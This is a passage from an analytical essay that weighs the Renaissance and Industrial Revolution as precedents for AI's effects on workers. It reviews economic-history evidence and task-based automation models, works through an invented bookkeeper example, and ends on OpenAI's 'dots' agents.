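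Patronage, the funding and direction of art or inquiry by a few rich people or institutions, paid for most of what we now admire in the period. Princes, popes, bankers, guilds and churches commissioned art, and they usually knew what they wanted. When the Florentine painter Domenico Ghirlandaio agreed in 1485 to paint an altarpiece for the city's foundling hospital, his contract required him to follow an agreed drawing and specified the quality of the blue pigment. Ghirlandaio had enormous skill but limited control over how to use it. Ordinary Florentines could admire the result in church but had no other part in it.

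Scientists depended on patrons too. Few could live by selling books, because the market was small and other printers could pirate anything that sold. Scientists worked for universities and rulers instead. Galileo did both, leaving his professorship in Padua to become court mathematician in Florence.

Printing improved professors' bargaining position because scholars could now become known in other places. Dittmar collected the payrolls of seven Italian universities and found that the median professor earned about the same as a skilled worker before printing and about twice as much afterwards. Science professors' pay rose most, particularly after they published scientific work. The pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers hardly changed. The best-educated men in Italy therefore gained relative to everyone else, which the LSE article calls a "great expansion" in inequality.

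Dittmar also found more science and invention where more rulers competed, but only after printing arrived. This seems plausible, because a scholar wanted by two courts can ask for better terms, while one with a single possible patron has to study the subjects that patron likes. If Koopman is right that AI firms would become the new patrons, the number of firms would matter too.

### Religious war and witch trials

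Print was useful to religious campaigners for the same reasons it was useful to merchants. After Martin Luther attacked the practices of the Catholic Church in 1517, pamphlets in German made him the first best-selling author. Dittmar and Seabold found that his ideas spread further in cities where several printers were already competing. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and welfare, so the religious upheaval also gave some people new abilities.

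It also led to wars. Between 1500 and 1600 the Netherlands saw long fighting between Catholics and Protestants, and its printing cities grew 19 percentage points less than its other cities. In Germany the worst fighting came just after the Renaissance, in the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, when the output of the presses fell by about 80 per cent. Rulers had other reasons to fight, and nobody can say how much of this would have happened without print. But Dittmar thinks religious conflict may have cancelled out the economic benefits of printing in some places.

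Witch trials are a more direct case, because the book was a manual. Heinrich Kramer, a friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Evil-Doers") in 1487. He told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict witches, and defended torture and hearsay where courts did not normally allow them. Officials who had never run a witch trial could learn how from his book, much as an apprentice could learn about interest from a printed arithmetic. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them.

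*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) examines when 553 cities held their first witch trials. The odds of a first trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had published roughly three editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years than when they had published one. Cities were also much more likely to hold a first trial if others nearby had just done so. The researchers admit that printers may have been responding to existing demand for persecution. But they point out that only five of the nine cities where printers issued the book held any trials, which is not what one would expect if local demand had driven the printing.

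The 30 per cent figure seems to me to have a more serious weakness. Cities near the presses that issued the book were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones, so the figure comes from comparing decades with many editions to decades with few. Other things, such as religious tension, also changed over those decades. The study makes it likely that print spread the idea of witch-hunting, but it is weaker evidence of how much.

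### A golden age for whom?

The historian Ada Palmer (2025) argues in *Inventing the Renaissance* that the period was "a darker, grimmer age" for those who lived through it than the so-called Dark Ages. She says Europeans turned to ancient Rome because centuries of conflict had made them desperate, and that later generations built up the myth of a golden age for political reasons. If she is right, the period's art is poor evidence that people lived well, since hardship may be part of the reason they paid for it.

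Open Letters Review's *Inventing the Renaissance by Ada Palmer* objects that the golden age Palmer criticizes is a straw man, which Lee had already refuted in a 2014 book. That may be a fair complaint about what historians believe, but Altman was not addressing historians. His comparison appeals to people only if they imagine the Renaissance as a good time to be alive, which is the belief Palmer disputes.

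The best defence of the Renaissance is what it led to. Dittmar found that Italian universities shifted their teaching towards science after printing arrived and before the Reformation began. He quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who regards the scientific revolution as in many ways the prelude to the ideas behind the Industrial Revolution. This is compatible with Palmer's view, since a bricklayer of 1590 got nothing from the steam engines his descendants would build. It is also awkward for Altman, because it makes the Renaissance an early stage of the Industrial Revolution, whereas he offers it as the alternative.

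The Renaissance expanded different kinds of ability for different people. A few, such as professors whom rival employers wanted, gained control over their work, while labourers probably lost some because they had to work more days to buy the same bread. Printers could get more done with the help of their tools, as could merchants with a table of interest rates. The period did most for unaided skill, although mainly among men in towns who could already read or could afford to learn. Platter, for example, still knew his Hebrew without the book. He had little choice but to learn it, since a grammar could explain a verb but could not translate the sentence for him.

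## What the Industrial Revolution did to workers

Altman's complaint that the Industrial Revolution turned people into cogs is nearly as old as the factories. People who make it usually mean that work became dull, that somebody else set its pace and that it paid badly. These problems did not always occur together. Some of the worst-paid workers of the period worked at home on their own looms, with no foreman to tell them when to start.

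### The history of the cog

The Scottish economist Adam Smith worried about repetitive work before machines were a major cause of it. He opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. In the chapter *Of the Division of Labor* (Econlib's edition), he described pin-making as about eighteen operations. He had seen ten men share these operations and estimated that together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained man working alone could not make twenty. The ten men were poor and had only mediocre machinery, so much of the gain must have come from how they divided the work.

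Later in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith was alarmed by the same division of labour. He wrote that a man who spends his life on one or two simple operations has no difficulties to think through, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can. Smith expected this to happen to most working people unless the government tried to prevent it. He was guessing about the pin-makers' minds, and he assumed that people learn mainly from their jobs. But he had noticed that output can rise while skill falls, since ten men could make thousands of pins without any of them knowing how to make a whole one.

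A much-quoted passage from the 1830s describes men, women and children "yoked together with iron and steam", and a living machine "chained fast to the iron machine", which never tires. Writers often credit the passage to the Manchester doctor James Kay, a mistake that the blog Ecological Headstand (2011) traced to a 1903 history of factory laws. The blog found the two halves of the passage side by side in an 1835 book on the cotton industry.

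Critics of capitalism described people as parts of a machine, and the French free-market economist Frédéric Bastiat used the same image against socialists. In 1848 he accused them of wanting to run society as a machine with ordinary people as its lifeless cogs and wheels, according to Liberty Fund's *Bastiat criticizes the socialists of wanting to be the “Great Mechanic”*.

Karl Marx begins the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867) with John Stuart Mill's doubt that any invention had yet lightened anyone's day's work. Marx replied that owners brought in machines to make goods more cheaply and to get more unpaid work out of each day, not to lighten the work. He argued that a craftsman uses his tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker. He blamed this on the "capitalistic application" of machinery, which leaves open whether the same machines would do less harm under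 other owners.

Around 1900, long after the Industrial Revolution, the American engineer Frederick Taylor turned the idea of the worker as a cog into a management method. He came from a rich family but began as an apprentice in a Philadelphia machine shop, which was common there for young men with well-off parents, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship*. He learned in the shop that skilled men knew far more about the work than their managers did, so they could set their own pace. Under his "scientific management", managers timed each movement with a stopwatch, chose the quickest method and gave the workers written instructions. Taylor also wanted to pay workers more for meeting their targets, so they could earn a decent living under his system.

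### The handloom weavers

Handloom cotton weavers are the best-known victims of the machines. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces their history from their best years to their worst.

Automating cotton spinning raised the demand for people to do the next task, weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's mule, a new spinning machine, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. Many former spinners took up weaving, and by 1788 there were 108,000 handloom weavers. In the good years between 1780 and 1800, a weaver was said to earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

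A handloom weaver shared the work with his family. Young children wound yarn onto bobbins, and older ones looked for faults in the cloth. The weaver worked the treadles that parted the long threads, threw the shuttle between them and beat each new thread into place. He decided when to start and stop and how hard to work.

The power loom parted the lengthwise threads, threw the shuttle between them and beat each new thread into place by itself. Factory workers replaced empty shuttles and joined broken threads, while a mechanic repaired the looms. Factory owners could now replace experienced men with women and children, whom they paid less and found easier to control. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver working at home.

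Handloom weavers earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. Averaged across these foods, the amount fell from 281 pounds in the years around 1800 to 103 pounds in the years around 1820.

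The power loom explains the timing of the fall in handloom weavers' pay less well than Acemoglu and Johnson's account suggests. By 1820 the weavers had already lost nearly three-fifths of their pay, but Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and still had 240,000 handloom weavers, so most cotton cloth must still have come from handlooms. The number of handloom weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806, even as their pay fell, because plain weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up. It seems likely that overcrowding caused much of the early fall in pay and that power looms, which numbered at least 100,000 by 1833, then made recovery impossible. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, also thought that mechanisation forced wages down most decisively after 1820.

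Overcrowding also makes it doubtful that the weavers lost a rare skill. Acemoglu and Johnson introduce them as skilled artisans, but later say that the trade generally needed little skill. It is much clearer that the weavers lost income and control over their work.

Many weavers stayed at their looms at home even when factories paid better. There were far too few factory jobs for them all, and some also hated the idea of the factory. The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, wrote that a weaving family would give up the freedom to eat together when they chose, however poor the meal, and to talk or sing as they worked. Entering the mill meant becoming "a servant or a 'hand'". By the 1830s, though, observers thought that weavers at home were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. They still had no foreman, but cloth now sold for so little that they had hardly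 any choice about their hours.

The weavers' collapse may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could. He wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work labour does, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think that events probably persuaded him, since he had rejected the same argument from another economist in 1817. *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a short summary from MIT's Stone Center, treats this as established. But nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind, and Joel Mokyr reads the chapter as saying that machines would raise the demand for labour in the long run.

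### Engels' pause

The average British worker, not only the weaver, gained little in the early Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain with real wages, meaning pay measured by what it buys. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the pause in wages after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers.

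Nobody at the time kept such statistics. Allen calculated output per worker by taking other historians' estimates of national income for a few years, such as 1780, 1801 and 1831, filling in the years between, and dividing by the number of people at work. For wages, he took Charles Feinstein's estimates of what manual workers earned and adjusted them for the cost of living. He raised them by 14 per cent in every year to allow for clerks, shopkeepers and others who earned more, assuming their advantage stayed the same. Profits are whatever remains of national income after wages and rents, so any error in the wages also makes the profits wrong. By this calculation, the share of national income going to the owners of capital rose from about 20 per cent to over 40.

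Allen's explanation is that Britain ran short of capital. Suppose an invention lets each worker do what two did before. The country now has, in effect, twice as many workers, but no more mills, houses or machines for them to use. Capital is scarce, so its owners earn a higher return. Their share of income also rises, because labour cannot easily replace capital. They save and invest part of their profits until there is enough capital for the new methods, and wages start to rise with output. In Allen's model, this happened around the middle of the century.

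Allen also ran the model without population growth, and the pause disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. The model explains clearly how a pause could end without a revolution or a trade union, but it is weaker as proof that this one did, because Allen set some of its numbers to match the shifts in income he wanted to explain.

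Other historians dispute both of the figures that define the pause. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts, who had helped to produce the estimates that Allen used, corrects the figure for growth in output per worker from 46 to 39 per cent. Estimates of real wage growth over the same sixty years vary much more. Crafts reports 12 per cent from Feinstein, 18 per cent with Allen's own cost-of-living index, 35 per cent from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5 per cent from Gregory Clark. Real wages grew less than a third as much as output per worker by Feinstein's estimate, but more than output per worker by Clark's, which would make workers the main winners.

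Clark's result depends largely on his price index. Allen accepts some of its prices but argues that others are worse than the ones they replaced. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, even Clark's series shows little or no rise in real wages until well into the 1810s, while Feinstein's and Allen's show little until the middle or late 1820s. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long the pause lasted. Even Clark's 46.5 per cent rise is only about 0.6 per cent a year.

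Daily wages don't show how much workers earned in a year, because the number of days they worked is uncertain, as it is for the Renaissance builders. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) tries to avoid this problem by using 6,800 payments to men on yearly contracts, mostly in farming, and adding the value of their food and lodging. These yearly incomes grew more than daily wages had suggested. But the number of days a day labourer would have had to work to earn as much also rose, from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 in the Industrial Revolution.

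Workers probably earned much of their extra income by working more. The estimate assumes that day labourers and men on yearly contracts earned about the same in a year. That may overstate what day labourers earned, since they could not always find work. If so, their incomes grew less than the estimate implies.

Crafts also rejects the idea that factory owners gained at the workers' expense. Labour's share of national income is pay per worker divided by output per worker, and both have to be measured in the same prices. Allen adjusted pay for the prices of what workers bought, and output for the prices of what Britain produced, which included cotton cloth that got cheaper every year. When Crafts used the same prices for both, he found that labour's share was 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840. Profits grew at the expense of landlords, whose share fell by more than half between 1770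 and 1860. But Allen had also compared pay and output without adjusting either for prices, and found that labour's share fell from 50 to 45 per cent between 1801 and 1841, so it is still unclear whether labour's share fell.

Cheap cloth would have helped landlords more than labourers, whose families spent most of their money on food and so gained little from it. By Crafts's own figures, the buying power of workers' earnings rose by less than 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820.

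He considers this quite a good outcome, because in earlier centuries such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. He also doubts that the period is a useful precedent for AI, because its technology spread slowly. Before 1830, steam power added no more than about 0.02 per cent a year to output per worker.

These figures are averages, and machines did not affect everyone equally. In the cotton factories, where productivity was rising fastest, real wages fell by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820. In the countryside, threshing machines took away the winter work of many farm labourers, who rioted in the early 1830s.

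### Skills lost and gained

Deskilling can mean that a person loses a skill or that a job stops needing one. *Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (de Pleijt and Weisdorf, 2015) measured the skill that jobs needed. It used church registers from 26 parishes to find the occupations of more than 30,000 Englishmen between 1550 and 1850, and graded each occupation by the education and training it required. The share of men in unskilled jobs was about 20 per cent until 1700 and had risen to 39 per cent by the early nineteenth century.

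The registers give an occupation for only 13 per cent of the men in the late sixteenth century but 69 per cent in the early nineteenth. If clergymen at first recorded mainly the more respectable trades, labourers would seem to multiply even if their real share never changed. However, deskilling still appears when the analysis is limited to years in which the registers gave nearly every man's occupation. National figures also show the unskilled share rising, from 29 per cent in 1688 to 42 per cent in 1841, but that is an increase of less than half, not a doubling.

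Factories can explain only part of the change, which began in the eighteenth century, before there were many factories. It also happened in farming, where land passed into fewer hands and hired labourers replaced smallholders. In Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, the unskilled share of men was 11 per cent around 1725 and 10 per cent around 1812, while in neighbouring Cheshire it doubled.

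Lancashire's figures are less reassuring than they look. In 1812 the power loom had barely arrived, and the county still had many handloom weavers, whom the study counts as having some skill. The study also leaves out women and children, who made up most of the early factory workforce.

Machines also created skilled work, because people had to build, install and mend them. In two of the larger parishes, the share of men who installed or ran machines, or worked in trades such as joiner, turner and wright, grew modestly, but not enough to make up for the loss of semi-skilled weavers, tanners and smiths. The need for clerks, teachers and shopkeepers grew too. Crafts cites estimates that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Older weavers were unlikely to move into the new skilled jobs, though their children might find work in occupations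 such as teaching.

### How workers came to share the gains

Over two centuries the gains were enormous. In England around 1840, life expectancy at birth was about forty, and roughly one child in four died before age five. Life expectancy is now about eighty, and fewer than one child in two hundred dies that young. By 1900 many working families could buy cotton clothes, imported meat and train tickets to the seaside. This spread of cheap goods is part of what Koopman hopes to see again.

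Health in the cities got worse before it improved. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and one group of streets there had 33 privies for 7,095 people. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread easily. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, death rates in the textile towns rose from the 1820s. Mokyr thinks city life was bad, and perhaps getting worse, until at least the 1850s.

Allen explains the later gains largely without politics. In his account, competition for workers raised wages once investors had built enough mills and railways. He thinks cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate helped but were not essential.

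Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher output does not have to raise wages. Employers hire based on how much another worker would add to output, which may be very little in a mill where machines do most of the work. Pay is more likely to rise when technology also creates new tasks for people. They argue that such tasks became common only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry needed more designers, repairers and clerks. The growth of the lower middle class before 1846 suggests that new tasks arrived somewhat earlier, though still too late to help most of the weavers.

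Workers had little power at first. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote. Workers had no legal right to bargain together, and factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. Later, workers gained the vote and unions gained the right to negotiate pay and conditions.

This explains shorter hours and safer mills better than it explains the first rise in wages. Average real wages were growing steadily by about 1840, but most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Parliament also limited children's work in textile mills in 1833 and set a ten-hour day for women and young people there in 1847, long before most of their families had a vote. Workers had protested for years, and some wealthy reformers had supported them.

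Schooling also came too late to start the rise in wages, since England did not set out to provide a school place for every child until 1870. After that, it probably helped people move into the new office and technical jobs. Schooling was also the kind of remedy Smith had wanted for his pin-makers.

Children's survival depended most on public health. A labourer with a pay rise could buy better food, but not a sewer for his street. Infant deaths in England fell little before about 1900, some sixty years after wages had begun to rise. Clean water and drains needed taxes, engineers and councils willing to overrule landlords. This history supports OpenAI's policy paper, at least on this point.

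In all of these accounts, workers waited a long time for wages to catch up with productivity. Mokyr and his colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, say that by many estimates it took longer than an average working lifetime. Someone who started work in 1800 might have seen the improvement only in old age.

### The machines or their owners

Dividing the work had already turned Smith's pin-makers into cogs, with hardly any machinery. Some machines left their users fairly free. The spinning jenny was small enough for a cottage and let one person spin many threads at once, at whatever hours suited her. The water frame needed a mill and replaced the spinner's skill. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that the patent machines mostly belonged to the rich, whereas the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", but they did not object to faster spinning itself.

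Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that harsh factory conditions were a choice. The best evidence is that later in the nineteenth century, when factories had more machines than ever, people worked shorter hours in them and owners could no longer employ very young children. Parliament shortened the working day without stopping the machines, so the machines had not required such brutal hours.

The machines did limit the choices, however. A water wheel or steam engine drives a whole building of looms at once, so it is wasteful to run it for one weaver who prefers to work at night. Weavers in Coventry partly solved this in the 1850s by working in rows of houses with looms on the top floor, where a shared steam engine drove the looms through a shaft along the row. This let them work at home and keep some of their independence. But the arrangement did not last long, because Coventry's ribbon trade collapsed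 after Britain opened its market to French silk in 1860.

Control over their work was not enough to protect the handloom weavers, who had more of it than anyone in the mills but were poorer. Cheap machine-made cloth would have driven down the price of handwoven cloth no matter who owned the power looms. But if the weavers had owned the power looms, they would have had the profits to live on and could have decided together when to stop the engine that drove them.

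## When a tool extends a worker and when it replaces one

Spinning machines gave handloom weavers more work, while the power loom did the weaving itself. Economists have models that distinguish these two cases, which make Altman's contrast between capable people and cogs more precise, at least for jobs and pay.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known task-based model of automation. They treat producing anything, say a car or a tax return, as a list of tasks. Firms give each task to people or machines, depending on which is cheaper.

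When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, and wages make up a smaller share of the product's value. This is the displacement effect. The product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and firms need more people for the tasks machines still cannot do. This is the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks, and if people do them better than machines, workers regain part of the share they lost. This is the new-task effect.

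The three effects add up, because total wages are the value of everything produced multiplied by the share of it that goes to workers. For small changes, in percentages:

change in total wages = productivity effect − displacement effect + new-task effect

Acemoglu and Restrepo's full equation also has terms for shifts between industries and changes in relative prices. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 a country produces, and automation cuts this to $54. Output then has to grow by about 11 per cent to keep total wages where they were. If new tasks bring the workers' share back up to $57, growth of about 5 per cent is enough.

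In this model, a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Suppose a task accounts for a quarter of a product's cost, and either machine would take it from the same people. A machine that does the task for almost nothing makes the product nearly 25 per cent cheaper, which may attract many new customers. A machine that does it for 4 per cent less than people charge makes the product only 1 per cent cheaper, which hardly anyone will notice. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind a "so-so" technology.

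This is some comfort to anyone who expects AI to keep improving, unless machines become excellent at everything. The productivity effect helps workers only while people still do some of the tasks.

The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Such jobs tend to pay more because few people have the expertise for them yet. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) note that official American statistics did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. They also warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value. Few of the factory workers who lost their jobs to automation became programmers. If new jobs took about half a century to employ 18 per cent of workers, new kinds of work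 may also come too slowly to offset a fast wave of automation.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

The task model is mainly about how much of a job machines take over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson think that which part they take over matters just as much. In *Expertise* (2025), they compare two American occupations that did a lot of routine record-keeping and so seemed equally exposed to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

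Computers took the simple tasks from accounting clerks and the expert tasks from stockroom workers. Accounting software did the filing and arithmetic, which left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, so those who could earned more. In the stockroom, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and price calculations, which had required training. The remaining work was counting boxes and shelving them, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

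This reasoning assumes that expertise works like a ladder, so that a person can do every task at or below her own level but none above it. It also assumes that the tasks left in a job stay together, and each worker has to do all of them. Autor and Thompson give the example of professionals who file their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. If AI made it easy to split up such jobs, firms could give the simple tasks that remain to lower-paid workers, and the experts would gain from a different arrangement than the one in the model.

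To test the idea on 303 occupations without deciding for themselves which tasks were hard, they measured expertise by the vocabulary of official task descriptions. A word counts as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary writing and, when it appears, belongs to a predictable subject, as terms from plumbing or ornithology do. They then matched the task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 by similarity of meaning to find which tasks each job had lost, kept or gained.

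Autor and Thompson report in the later essay that when a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, its pay rose by 18 per cent. Employment in the job tended to fall. Gaining tasks had a separate effect, raising both employment and pay. According to the essay, pay falls in jobs that lose tasks, but the original paper found no fall.

The evidence has weaknesses. A measure based on rare words may partly capture jargon. A task can also disappear from a job description because the work moved abroad or because an official rewrote the description. The data end in 2018, before chatbots. Autor and Thompson also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have shrunk because software made each clerk so productive that fewer could do all the work customers wanted. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

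A tool's effect on pay also depends on productivity. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) predict that if a job loses a quarter of its tasks, pay will rise if those tasks were simple but fall or stay level if they required expertise. In both cases each worker produces more, which supports pay even when losing expert tasks makes the job easier to enter.

### Ten bookkeepers

An invented example shows how the two models fit together. Ten bookkeepers each serve 20 clients a week. Every client needs 1.5 hours of data entry and half an hour of advice, so each bookkeeper works 40 hours a week. The client pays the bookkeeper $100 directly, so she earns $50 an hour.

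Now suppose AI takes over the data entry, and its maker charges $10 per client. The bookkeeper spends half an hour advising each client instead of two hours on advice and data entry, so she can serve 80 a week. If competition cuts her fee from $100 to $40, she keeps $30 per client after paying for the AI. That is $60 an hour, a fifth more than she used to earn.

How many of the ten keep their jobs depends on how many new clients the lower fee attracts. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, here called e. The old fee was 2.5 times the new one, so the number of clients grows by a factor of 2.5^e, and the number of jobs is:

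10 × 0.25 × 2.5^e

Whatever the value of e, AI takes over three-quarters of what the bookkeepers did. If e is 1, the number of clients rises from 200 to 500, and there is work for about 6 bookkeepers. If e is 1.5, there are about 790 clients and 10 jobs, so the growth in demand almost makes up for the lost work. If e is 2, there are 1,250 clients and 16 jobs.

It is hard to say which value of e is realistic. Many café owners who do their own accounts would happily pay $40 to stop. But once they have all signed up, a further cut in the fee brings in nobody else, so e probably falls as the market fills. The fee also might not fall to begin with. If a single firm controlled the software and kept the savings, clients would still pay about $100, no new ones would come, and there would be work for only two or three bookkeepers, whatever the value of e.

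The formula also assumes that the town has enough people who can give good advice. If only eight of the ten can, the firm cannot fill 16 jobs, however many clients call. Those eight can ask for more money, so the fee won't fall as far. This is Autor and Thompson's barrier to entry, and it is hardest on beginners, who used to learn the trade by typing up other people's receipts and now have nowhere to start.

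Suppose instead that AI takes over the advice, again for $10 per client, and leaves the data entry. Each client still needs 1.5 hours, so a bookkeeper can serve about 27 a week. But anyone careful who can type can now do the job. If newcomers bid the pay down by a third, to about $33 an hour, the fee comes to $60, and the number of jobs is 10 × 0.75 × (1/0.6)^e.

| | AI takes the data entry | AI takes the advice |
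|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's time per client (was 2 hours) | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Fee per client (was $100) | $40 | $60 |
| Hourly pay (was $50) | $60 | $33 |
| Jobs if e = 1 (was 10) | about 6 | 12 or 13 |
| Jobs if e = 1.5 | about 10 | about 16 |
| Jobs if e = 2 | about 16 | about 21 |

The second case has more jobs, but an experienced bookkeeper loses a third of her pay, and after a few years without advising anybody she will probably have lost much of that skill too. A school-leaver, however, gets a job she could not have had before. Autor and Thompson say that whether either outcome is good or bad depends on where a person starts and what a society wants.

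The founders Altman describes, who have an idea but no technical skill, are in the same position as the school-leaver. They benefit because AI has removed the expert task that kept them out, but the same change lowers the value of a programmer's training.

The example also shows the displacement effect. If AI takes over the data entry and e is 1, clients still spend $20,000 a week in total, but $5,000 of it now goes to the maker of the AI. If e is 2, they spend $50,000, and the bookkeepers together earn far more than before, even after the AI maker takes its share.

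### Who sets the pace

This calculation leaves out workers' control over their work. The bookkeeper who gives only advice is better paid, but seeing 80 clients a week means sixteen half-hour conversations a day, with no quiet hour of typing in between. In her own practice, she can see 67 clients, earn what she did before and take most of Friday off, but at a firm, scheduling software may book her for all 80.

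The example also assumes that nobody needs to check the AI's entries. Suppose each client has 50 entries a week, and checking one properly takes 20 seconds. That adds about 17 minutes per client and reduces the number of clients she can serve from 80 to about 51. A firm that has already promised its clients the lower fee will be tempted to give her less time than she needs for checking and still hold her responsible for the mistakes.

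In discussions of automation, a "centaur" is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a horse's body. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who has to assist a machine a "reverse centaur". One of his examples is a delivery driver whom cameras watch and score. Another is a radiologist whose hospital keeps her on to approve an AI's readings of scans faster than she can examine them, and to take the blame when it misses a tumour. Marx said much the same of factory workers, but Doctorow's radiologist is highly trained and may be well paid.

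Much depends on whether the worker or the AI does the checking, and a firm could use the same software either way. If a bookkeeper makes the entries and the AI points out possible mistakes, she sets the pace and decides whether they are mistakes. If the AI makes the entries and she checks them, she has to keep up with however many it produces. She also has to stay alert for rare mistakes, which most people find difficult for more than a short time.

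It is easy to confuse a worker's skill with their control over the work. Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse in 2013, who said "we are machines, we are robots", as evidence that inventory systems had removed the expert part of the job. But the quote is just as much a complaint about control. Autor and Thompson think Amazon's robots may now make the remaining warehouse jobs more technical, better paid and scarcer, but these changes wouldn't necessarily give workers more say over how they work.

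### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI developers have been too drawn to imitating people ever since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in a written conversation. A machine that closely imitates a worker can take her place, so her employer needs her less and she has less bargaining power. A machine that does something she can't do makes her more useful, so she can demand part of the gain.

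People who lose their bargaining power at work may also lose the political power they would need to change the situation. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap and thinks that several groups have too strong an incentive to push society into it. Engineers can use human performance as a clear target. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine than to reorganise the work around both. American law also taxes wages more than income from capital, which makes replacing workers cheaper.

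In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics and all the leisure they wanted, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Brynjolfsson argues that most of our prosperity comes from doing things that people could not do before, rather than from doing old things with less labour. This is probably the best economic argument for wanting the kind of Renaissance Altman describes. But it assumes that Daedalus's machines could not invent anything. A machine that could do a researcher's job might have given the Greeks vaccines too, without making any of them more capable.

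The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one person's work often augments somebody else's. Their example is navigation software. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Once software could find the way, many people who had never studied the streets could drive passengers for a living. A government that discouraged automation to protect the taxi drivers would have kept these people out of the job.

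Full automation can also free people in ways that partial automation cannot. A car that drives itself except in emergencies still needs a licensed driver to watch the road for hours in case he has to take over, which makes him close to a reverse centaur. A car that never needs a driver would let him sleep, and would let a blind person travel alone. Washing machines similarly freed people from scrubbing clothes, and few owners would prefer a tool that only made them better at it.

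People who own washing machines keep the time they save, but a laundress who scrubbed for a living lost her income. Automating paid work frees only those who have something else to live on. Autor and Thompson take seriously a possible future in which machines are so capable and cheap that human expertise loses its economic value. Goods would still be scarce but labour would not, and they worry about how people would get an income and whether democracy would stay stable. They borrow the phrase "intolerable abundance" from the economist Herbert Simon, who meant it as a joke.

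Brynjolfsson and his critics therefore agree on more than the title of his essay suggests. The choice between them depends largely on whether people can keep an income and some power when nobody needs their work. Someone can welcome machines that do whole jobs if they trust governments to arrange this, but will otherwise want machines that still require human workers.

### What OpenAI launched at DevDay

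Altman opened the keynote with dots, a product he said he had been waiting years for. Dots are AI agents inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Users name their dot and choose a shape for it, such as a frog or a cloud. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives the dot a goal and defines what it may do on its own, and it keeps working between conversations.

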